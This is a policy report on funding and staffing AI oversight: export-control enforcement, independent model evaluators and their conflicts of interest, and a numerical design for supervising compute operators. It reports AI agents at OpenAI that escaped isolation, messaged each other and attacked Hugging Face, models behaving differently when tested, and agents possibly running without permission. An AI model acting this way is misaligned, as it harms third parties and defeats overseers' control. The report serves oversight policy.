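The 40 extra officials abroad seem to be among the 290 new agents, although some accounts list them separately, because the 290 agents, 23 support staff and 57 others already add up to the 370 new enforcement posts. That would leave about 250 new agents for the US.

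BIS wants more tariff analysts than engineers. The analysts would work on investigations under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The engineers would assess goods, decide whether the goods need a licence and testify as technical witnesses in criminal cases. Their tasks do not include inspecting data centres, though an engineer who knew the chips well could help an officer prepare for a visit.

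### What Congress has voted

Congress has not yet enacted any of the increase. The House spending bill provides the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The committee approved the bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated 12 November, provides $414.2 million. The committee prepared it for a drafting session and had not voted on it.

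By 30 November the House had passed three of the year's 12 spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Until its funding bill becomes law, BIS runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding. The current one expires on 11 December, and if Congress hasn't replaced it by then, the government will have its third funding lapse of the year (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

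The White House wants an extension to 31 March. It asked for exceptions for programmes that it says cannot manage on last year's funding, but Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) does not mention BIS among them. Democrats will control both chambers from January and may reopen the spending levels.

A House committee's support does not guarantee funding. In July 2025 the committee's bill for fiscal 2026 matched the administration's request to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The final law provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. BIS received about two-fifths of the requested increase and, judging by the posts it now has, about 44 of the 245 extra staff.

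### Hiring engineers on one year's money

BIS first asked for 19 engineers in its 2026 budget request. It probably got few of them, because enforcement gained about 52 posts between 2024 and 2026 while the bureau as a whole gained about 44, which means the rest of the bureau shrank.

The delays come from the annual budget process. Congress passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2025 and funded agencies with stopgap measures all year. Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, and the president signed the bureau's appropriation on 23 January 2026, almost four months late, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026).

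If the stopgap lasted until 31 March 2027 and Congress then enacted the Senate's figure, BIS would have $117.5 million for the first half of the year and $296.7 million for the second. It would normally have to commit the $296.7 million by 30 September. If BIS, like the NRC, took 148 days to hire, an engineer whose post was funded on 1 April would start on 27 August. BIS might be able to advertise posts before the money arrived, but it couldn't safely promise anyone a job until then.

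An agency in that position can easily spend money on equipment, contractors and software licences, but finding engineers who understand AI chips takes longer. The Senate draft would help by letting BIS keep $94 million of the appropriation until it was spent, like a small version of the OCC's reserve. BIS would still have to pay the engineers in later years, and a Congress that had lost interest could decline to fund them.

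BIS has also kept trained staff it first hired with temporary money. In 2022 Congress gave it a one-off $22 million to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and BIS used some of this to create 57 temporary posts. It later moved 56 of the people in those posts into permanent jobs that had fallen vacant, 30 of them in licensing and export rules. This depended on having vacancies.

Pay is another difficulty. Unlike the financial supervisors, BIS hires under the General Schedule, which limits an engineer's salary to less than $200,000. Chip companies and AI developers can pay considerably more. The $308,000 that BIS budgets for each engineer also includes benefits, equipment and other costs.

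### Pressure from politicians

An exporter that dislikes a BIS decision has no fees to withdraw and can't move to another supervisor, so the bureau has no financial reason to please it. But delays hurt exporters, and annual appropriations give BIS little financial reason to hurry. Its 2027 budget request includes nothing aimed at the licence backlog, according to *More Guards, No Guides*. If exporters paid for licensing, as applicants pay the NRC for reviews, BIS would be more likely to hire licensing officers when applications rose. It would also depend more on companies that want their licences approved.

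Politicians influence the bureau most directly by choosing what to fund. Congress and successive administrations paid for a supply-chain office, agents after the invasion of Ukraine and, now, tariff investigations, each in response to an issue politicians cared about at the time. No comparable issue has drawn money to licensing, which may be why it gained one post in 11 years.

Lutnick also told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, and that agents bring in three to ten times their cost each year. To reach the lower figure, the 313 agents and support staff would have to produce $456 million in penalties a year, more than BIS collected from everyone in 2025. Penalties also vary a great deal. BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, probably nearly all of it from a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials,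 which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

If Congress judged the new agents by the fines they collected, they would have a reason to pursue large US companies that can pay rather than smugglers, whose shell companies may vanish before paying, even though the smugglers may be moving the most dangerous goods. An agency funded by fees would not have this incentive unless it also kept the penalties.

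Politicians can also influence individual decisions. The Entity List names foreign companies that face special restrictions on buying US goods. BIS added 465 entries in 2023, but Warren wrote in July 2026 that it had added none since 9 October 2025. She cited a report that it had refused to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. BIS had also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the restrictions to companies partly owned by those on the list. None of this requires many staff, so a staff shortage is a poor explanation. The administration may have had diplomatic reasons, since the list affects its negotiations with China.

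Warren also objected that BIS had given G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a licence. She pointed out that Emirati officials and entities had earlier invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. The letter contains no direct evidence that the investments influenced the decision.

ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the whole $215 million increase in the bureau's budget. Groups like this can help an agency that has no paying clients to defend it, but they also want particular results from it. BIS could get all the agents it asked for and still not act on their findings if its leaders chose not to list a company or deny a licence.

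## AI evaluation bodies, their hiring and their sources of money

The Bureau of Industry and Security can check where AI chips went, but its officers don't test the models that companies train on them. Several governments have set up separate bodies to test models, all of them a few years old. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test an AI company's models or safety practices, do similar work. The government bodies and third-party evaluators both need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and they usually need the companies' permission to do their work.

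### Public institutes that borrow expertise

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, like BIS. The current administration formed it by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which developers can decline to sign, whereas banks can't refuse an examination. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that industry sources had told The New York Times it was "sidelined".

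In February 2025 the institute also chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data for AI, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Developers could decide whether to share their results with the government, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money building their own testing infrastructure. Its case for speed is reasonable, since it already had a research arm that ran evaluations, while the FDIC needs three and a half years to train an examiner. But Scale also sold services to companies that build AI, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive.

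The UK's AI Security Institute has its own testers, and a lack of skill doesn't seem to have held them back in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) credits the institute with "immense technical expertise", but reports that it could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that those safeguards worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

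The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable AI models but lacks the capacity to do so, according to Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. Founders Pledge has recommended grants to nonprofits that help the office, including $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. Private donors are therefore paying for some of the technical work behind a public agency's enforcement. The office also pays METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for technical advice on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

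All three bodies recruit from a labour market that AI companies dominate. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Public agencies such as BIS also struggle to recruit specialists. Hiring contractors gets around pay limits and slow recruitment, but the contractor's staff gain the experience rather than the agency's, and an agency with few specialists of its own may be unable to judge whether a contractor's report is sound.

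### METR's money and staff

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known independent evaluator. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should test models. She had also been one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company. METR had 20 staff in early 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and somewhat fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026 (CNBC, 2026).

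Its funding has grown much faster. The table combines figures from CNBC and two METR publications, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.6 million | All contributions in METR's tax filing |
| October 2024 | About $17 million | Its share of one collaborative grant |
| November 2025 | About $15 million | What it said its three main lines of work could use in 2026 |
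| August 2026 | About $71 million | Commitments raised over six months |

The jump from $13.6 million to $71 million is smaller than it looks, because a commitment can cover several years. The October 2024 grant exceeded the total contributions METR reported for that year by $3.4 million, so at least that much must have counted towards later years. Still, donors promised METR almost five times what it had said its main projects could use in 2026.

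If each METR employee costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and computing, a staff of fifty would cost $25 million a year, and the $71 million would last nearly three years. The $500,000 is a guess, well above the $308,000 that BIS budgets for an engineer. On that estimate, METR is short of specialists more than of money, at least for now.

In spring 2026 METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its best contractors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR had already seen what the contractors could do, which a writing test and a video interview can't show. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026.

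Evaluators also recruit from AI companies. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, started the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. A rule against hiring anyone with industry ties would leave evaluators with very few candidates.

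An evaluator who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it, which creates a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. If an evaluator held $2 million of shares in her former employer, a report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost her $100,000. An evaluation body could keep her off work on that company until she had sold her shares, but a body with fewer than 50 staff might have nobody else who understood the company's systems as well.

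### Six days at OpenAI

METR's largest incident investigation shows what an evaluator can learn without legal powers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software weaknesses. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

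Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, who was under contract to METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and reported that the data were incomplete.

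METR's three-person team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. The team couldn't read all of this, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". The team spent at most 18 person-days, or about 144 hours, on OpenAI's premises, although it also worked elsewhere. By comparison, Signature Bank's examiners spent about 13,000 hours on the bank in the 2021 cycle.

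METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run experiments and analyse the data. That is about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024, and it could now afford to buy that access. OpenAI also let the team use the models at unusually high speed, which an ordinary customer can't simply buy.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. In exchange, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two could not agree how to describe. METR stated that OpenAI had not, except where noted.

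METR also admitted to a conflict that refusing payment could not remove. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it worried that a harsh report might deter them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. That worry affected its decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although METR stood by its conclusions. A resident bank examiner may also depend on managers' goodwill, but the bank can't end the examination if she loses it, or edit her report before its directors see it. Unlike METR's report, hers is not public.

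Evaluators who test new models before release often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model but gave it four, so SecureBio narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks these terms reflect the companies' bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change that.

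Evaluators have to keep secrets in return for access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, but believes no sensitive information got out. An evaluator that leaked a company's plans would probably lose access everywhere. That risk gives evaluators a stronger reason to be careful than a fine would, and a reason to treat doubtful cases as confidential.

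### Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators will test models and safeguards, including by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

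According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which lets them follow a model through training, watch the decisions that govern its release and speak directly to staff. This is much closer to a resident examiner's position than SecureBio's four days with a finished model. It may also suit the current state of the science better, because someone inside the company could also look at evidence from ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings in which researchers obtained them, and evaluators fear that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

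The right to publish is less clear. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents and give the public a more informed account of AI's benefits and risks. But it says no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Unless the contract gives Accenture the final say over its reports, Anthropic could limit what the public learns, as OpenAI could with METR's report.

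Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but it wants the money to come eventually from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funding. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the Accenture deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

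Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than five times METR's recent commitments, though some of it may pay for work other than examining Anthropic. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so an annual contract worth as much as $200 million would be about 0.3% of that, and Accenture could afford to lose it over an unwelcome finding.

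Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to dismiss. NPR reported that a different part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large firms, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. If that business is worth more than the evaluation work, Accenture's managers have a reason not to upset Anthropic, even if the evaluators don't care about it. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

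More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates, should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, and should not receive payment that depends on its findings. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control. Accenture appears to fall short of the first condition, unless its other work for Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

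METR meets these conditions more easily, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, but its *Why donate?* does not extend that rule to the companies' investors. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

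### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. Both sides agree that the stated reason was the handling of information but disagree about whether it was the real one.

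OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

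Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to send the three fired researchers any specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

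OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. Employers often keep such details private, so its silence is weak evidence for either account. The three could also have broken a rule that OpenAI had never made clear to them, or one that it enforced more strictly than usual because of their views.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make evaluation harder, because embedded evaluators need employees to talk to them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably say little, even to embedded evaluators. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help, particularly if someone outside the company judged alleged breaches.

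Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the episode to distance itself from METR. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, and METR published the results on 22 October. OpenAI's relationship with METR had clearly survived until then, though the two may have arranged the work before the dismissals.

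### What the new laws change

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organisations", which would employ evaluators to check AI companies' work. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether California should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes both laws and the group's task.

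Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. The companies may want credible evaluators, or may prefer these laws to stricter ones.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the bills, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A registry can identify auditors and exclude unqualified ones, but it can't remove this fear, because a registered auditor can still lose a client.

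From 1 January 2028, Illinois's law SB 315 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will choose their own auditors and can change them for the next audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists sees a danger in AI audits similar to that in bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating.

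The EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, NPR reported. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice promise more, including adequate access, information and time for qualified independent evaluators. SecureBio's experience suggests that the promise of time would be valuable if it were enforced.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also rely on independent verification organisations. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and Fathom, a policy nonprofit, helped draft it. In the model Fathom published in 2025, the government licenses these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping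 stuff".

Licensing lets the government punish an evaluator that rubber-stamps AI systems, but it doesn't settle who pays the evaluator. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed, and that didn't prevent the firm's audit failures. Licensing can offset the payer's influence only if the government checks evaluators' work and is prepared to withdraw licences, which requires officials who understand the tests.

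Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a different objection, that companies facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum needed to comply. That may be true, but the alternative is to rely on the companies that volunteer. In September, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary too.

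### Who could cut off the money

The four main funding sources differ in who can stop paying and why. The last column covers access, because even a well-funded evaluator can do little if a company shuts it out.

| Source | Example | Who could withdraw the money | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company examined | Accenture at Anthropic | The company | The company |
| Donors | METR | Each donor | The company |
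| Pooled levy | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | Each company if voluntary, the legislature if compulsory | The company, unless a law says otherwise |
| State | CAISI | Congress and the administration | The company under voluntary agreements, the agency if it has legal powers |

An evaluator can most easily lose its funding over an unfavourable report when the money comes from the company it examines, because that company is the one the report would hurt. A national bank can stop paying the OCC only by changing its charter, whereas Anthropic can presumably let a contract with an evaluator lapse. An evaluator with many clients would depend less on each one, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

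Donors have no AI model of their own to protect. METR lists many donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. Other organisations rely more on a few. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave the research group Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. If a donor loses interest, an evaluator can't replace a gift of that size by raising a fee.

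Donors who give because they fear AI may also prefer alarming results. METR's largest risk assessment, published in May 2026, does not appear biased in that direction. It found that AI agents inside four companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation or survive a serious effort to shut them down.

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they considered, $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and move assessors to a different company after a set period. The nonprofit would also need a protected channel for assessors to report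 interference.

With the fund, evaluators' income would no longer depend on what any one company thought of their reports. Five companies that each spent $100 billion on capital would contribute a combined $250 million a year, enough for 500 evaluators at $500,000 each, or ten organizations the size of METR. The fund could not hire that many people quickly, so it should save some of the money. Capital spending can fall sharply, and the levy would then shrink when companies under financial pressure might be tempted to cut safety work.

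A levy on capital spending would also fall more heavily on a company that builds its own data centres than on one that rents computing, even if both train equally powerful models. A levy on total spending on computing, whether bought or rented, would treat them more equally.

The proposal also begins with voluntary payments. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and the others might wonder why they were still paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that, as it does for US nuclear plants. The levy would need a law, and the legislature could later reduce it.

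State money is exposed to politics, as BIS's appropriations are. The administration reorganised the US institute and reportedly sidelined it without needing any AI company's consent, and companies that disliked the institute's work had no fees to withhold. But a state, unlike a donor or an industry fund, can also give evaluators a legal right of entry. Without that right, METR's team would still have had to wait for OpenAI's invitation to return in August, whoever paid for the visit.

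## A supervisor for compute operators, worked through in numbers

A compute supervisor would need both a legal right of entry and examiners who know what to look for. Researchers have worked out what the companies that run accelerator clusters could record about their customers, and the UK is close to letting a regulator inspect data centres, although for other reasons.

### Proposals and laws so far

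*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers, which rent out computing power, to check their customers as banks do. The checks would apply above a set amount of computation, which providers can easily estimate because they already bill by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour). Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would hire people to run the scheme. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

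*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave cloud providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, cutting off those who break the rules. The researchers argued that providers could probably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and measure its size, with data they mostly hold already. But without access to a customer's code and data, providers can't confirm what a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The study used a 2023 US presidential order as its example, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the legal starting point the researchers had planned to build on.

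Both proposals depend on the provider's own records, which is awkward when the provider also develops AI, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Banks also keep their own books, but it is the examiners' job to test them.

In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres an essential service and put them under Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the rules would cover data centres whose computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 megawatt (MW), or 10 MW if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. Ofcom could demand information, enter premises, inspect sites, interview staff and impose fines, including daily ones. The regime would exempt services run by the intelligence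 agencies and those that handle secret government data.

The bill is in its final stages. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* dates the bill's introduction to November 2025 and its committee stage in the House of Lords to September 2026. The Commons voted on the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) on the vote-tracking website Ayes and Noes. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming". Even after the bill becomes law, its data-centre rules will need further regulations before they take effect.

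Ofcom could charge data centres for all of this. According to the UK government's *Cost recovery*, regulators may recover their full costs, before or after incurring them, but do not have to. *What are the key areas of focus*, from the technology trade association techUK, says regulators must consult firms on how they will charge and may not make a profit. Regulators must also publish what firms have paid and still owe, and what the work cost, as a minister explained in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 17*.

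The MP Julian Lewis worried that regulators would have duties before they had the resources for them. The minister, Ian Murray, answered that the bill lets them cover their full costs, according to Julian Lewis' *DSIT Cyber Security and Resilience Network and Information Systems Bill*. That addresses the money but not the time it takes to find and train people.

Singapore passed a similar law in October 2026. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences, and the regulator can fine firms up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Like the British bill, the law covers whether data centres are secure and keep running. An inspector could find a site fully compliant under either one without asking who was renting the chips.

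### Counting the accelerators

A compute supervisor's examiners would start with how many accelerators a site has. Suppose an operator declares 250,000 at a site that draws 400 MW at full load, or 1.6 kilowatts for each accelerator, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. An examiner can compare that declaration with three other sets of records:

- The inventory lists each machine's serial number and location, and purchase and repair records should agree with it.
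- The network management software lists every device connected to the cluster's switches, so the number of ports in use should match the number of accelerators.
- The electricity meters show how much power the site drew, hour by hour.

Different departments usually keep these records, and the electricity company has its own copy of the meter readings. An operator that wanted to hide machines would have to alter all of them consistently.

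Power records are the hardest to falsify but also the least precise. Chips draw less when idle, and cooling needs change with the weather. If the examiner can predict the site's demand only to within 5%, her margin of error is 20 MW, enough to power 12,500 accelerators. She can therefore use the meters to detect a whole undeclared hall but not a few missing racks.

For those she has to walk the floor. If she picks 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory and 1% of the listed machines are missing, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The same sample would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the theft of 125 machines, or 0.05% of the total. She should also pick 300 machines on the floor and check that each is on the list, because the first sample can't reveal machines the operator left off.

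This work needs people who can read network and electrical records, such as network architects, electrical engineers and experienced data-centre technicians. A resident examiner could learn the routine parts, but a specialist should design the tests.

### Reading the scheduler's log

The scheduler's log shows how the operator used those machines. A typical entry gives a job's start and finish times, the machines it ran on and the account that ordered it. The examiner first has to confirm that the log is complete. In a 30-day month, 250,000 accelerators provide 180 million accelerator-hours, and the log and maintenance records together should account for every hour as work, idle time or repairs. Some schedulers number jobs in order, so a missing number may mean that an entry was deleted.

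The examiner then converts large jobs into amounts of computation. Suppose one customer runs 20,000 accelerators for the whole month and each sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second:

20,000 × 720 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The revoked US order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This job is about half that size, so a customer could keep a reportable run off the list by splitting it between two accounts. The examiner therefore has to group jobs by who pays for them, who owns the accounts and whether they ran on the same linked machines.

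If the operator can't explain gaps in the log that total 5% of the month's accelerator-hours, the missing 9 million hours could be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor might accept a 5% discrepancy in a warehouse's inventory, but a compute supervisor would have to set a much tighter limit.

For every job above a certain size, and a random sample of the rest, the examiner matches the account to a contract, an invoice and a payment. She also checks whether the job appears to match the customer's description. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while demand for a finished model rises and falls with its users. Customers could disguise one as the other, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion among the unsolved problems.

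The people who can do this are the administrators of large computing clusters, the software engineers who keep them running, and data analysts who can work with billions of measurements.

### Repeating the customer checks

To check customer screening, the examiner repeats the operator's work on a sample of files. She starts with the customer's name and legal documents, without the operator's conclusion. She traces the owners through company registers, checks them against sanctions and export-control lists, and asks whether the stated purpose fits the amount of computing bought. She then compares her answer with the operator's. If they differ, she finds out what the operator could have known at the time, since the customer may have changed hands later.

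Suppose the supervisor has 30 screening examiners who each spend 200 days a year on files, at two days a file. They could repeat 3,000 checks a year, or 150 for each of 20 operators. If an operator got 2% of its files wrong, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors.

Deliberate fronts are much rarer than careless files. If an operator had 2,000 customers and three were shell companies for a banned buyer, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time. Examiners should therefore choose many of the files by risk, such as those of newly formed companies with very large orders or customers whose bills someone else pays. Resellers need particular attention because the operator may have screened the reseller but not the people using the chips.

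Bank compliance staff, sanctions analysts, forensic accountants and export-control officers already do this kind of work. Bank examiners check similar files for money laundering.

### What these people earn

The pay figures below are US Bureau of Labor Statistics medians by occupation for May 2024, so current pay is probably a little higher.

| Work | Occupation | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
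| Counting accelerators | Network architect | $130,390 |
| | Electrical engineer | $111,910 |
| Reading scheduler logs | Software developer | $133,080 |
| | Systems administrator | $96,800 |
| Repeating customer checks | Financial examiner | $90,400 |
| | Compliance officer | $78,420 |

All of these medians are well below the General Schedule's limit of just under $200,000, so a compute supervisor could hire competent people in every row on ordinary government pay. But the medians include people who look after a small company's servers. Engineers who have run clusters of many thousands of accelerators are far scarcer, and their main employers are the operators the agency would examine. Pay is therefore a problem mostly for the scheduler work, and an agency could hire its screening examiners from banks or other supervisors without matching AI companies' salaries.

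### Five ways to hire

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Career staff | The agency keeps what they learn | Recruitment is slow |
| Appointments for a fixed term | They suit people who plan to return to industry | With four-year terms, a quarter leave each year |
| Secondees, on loan from another employer | They arrive trained | They go home after a year or two |
| Contractors | They start quickly | Their employer keeps the experience |
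| National laboratory staff | They have run some of the world's largest computers | Their laboratories work with AI and chip companies |

Staff seconded from the operators would know the most and have the clearest conflict of interest. The main US programme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, state governments, national laboratories and some nonprofits, but not ordinary companies.

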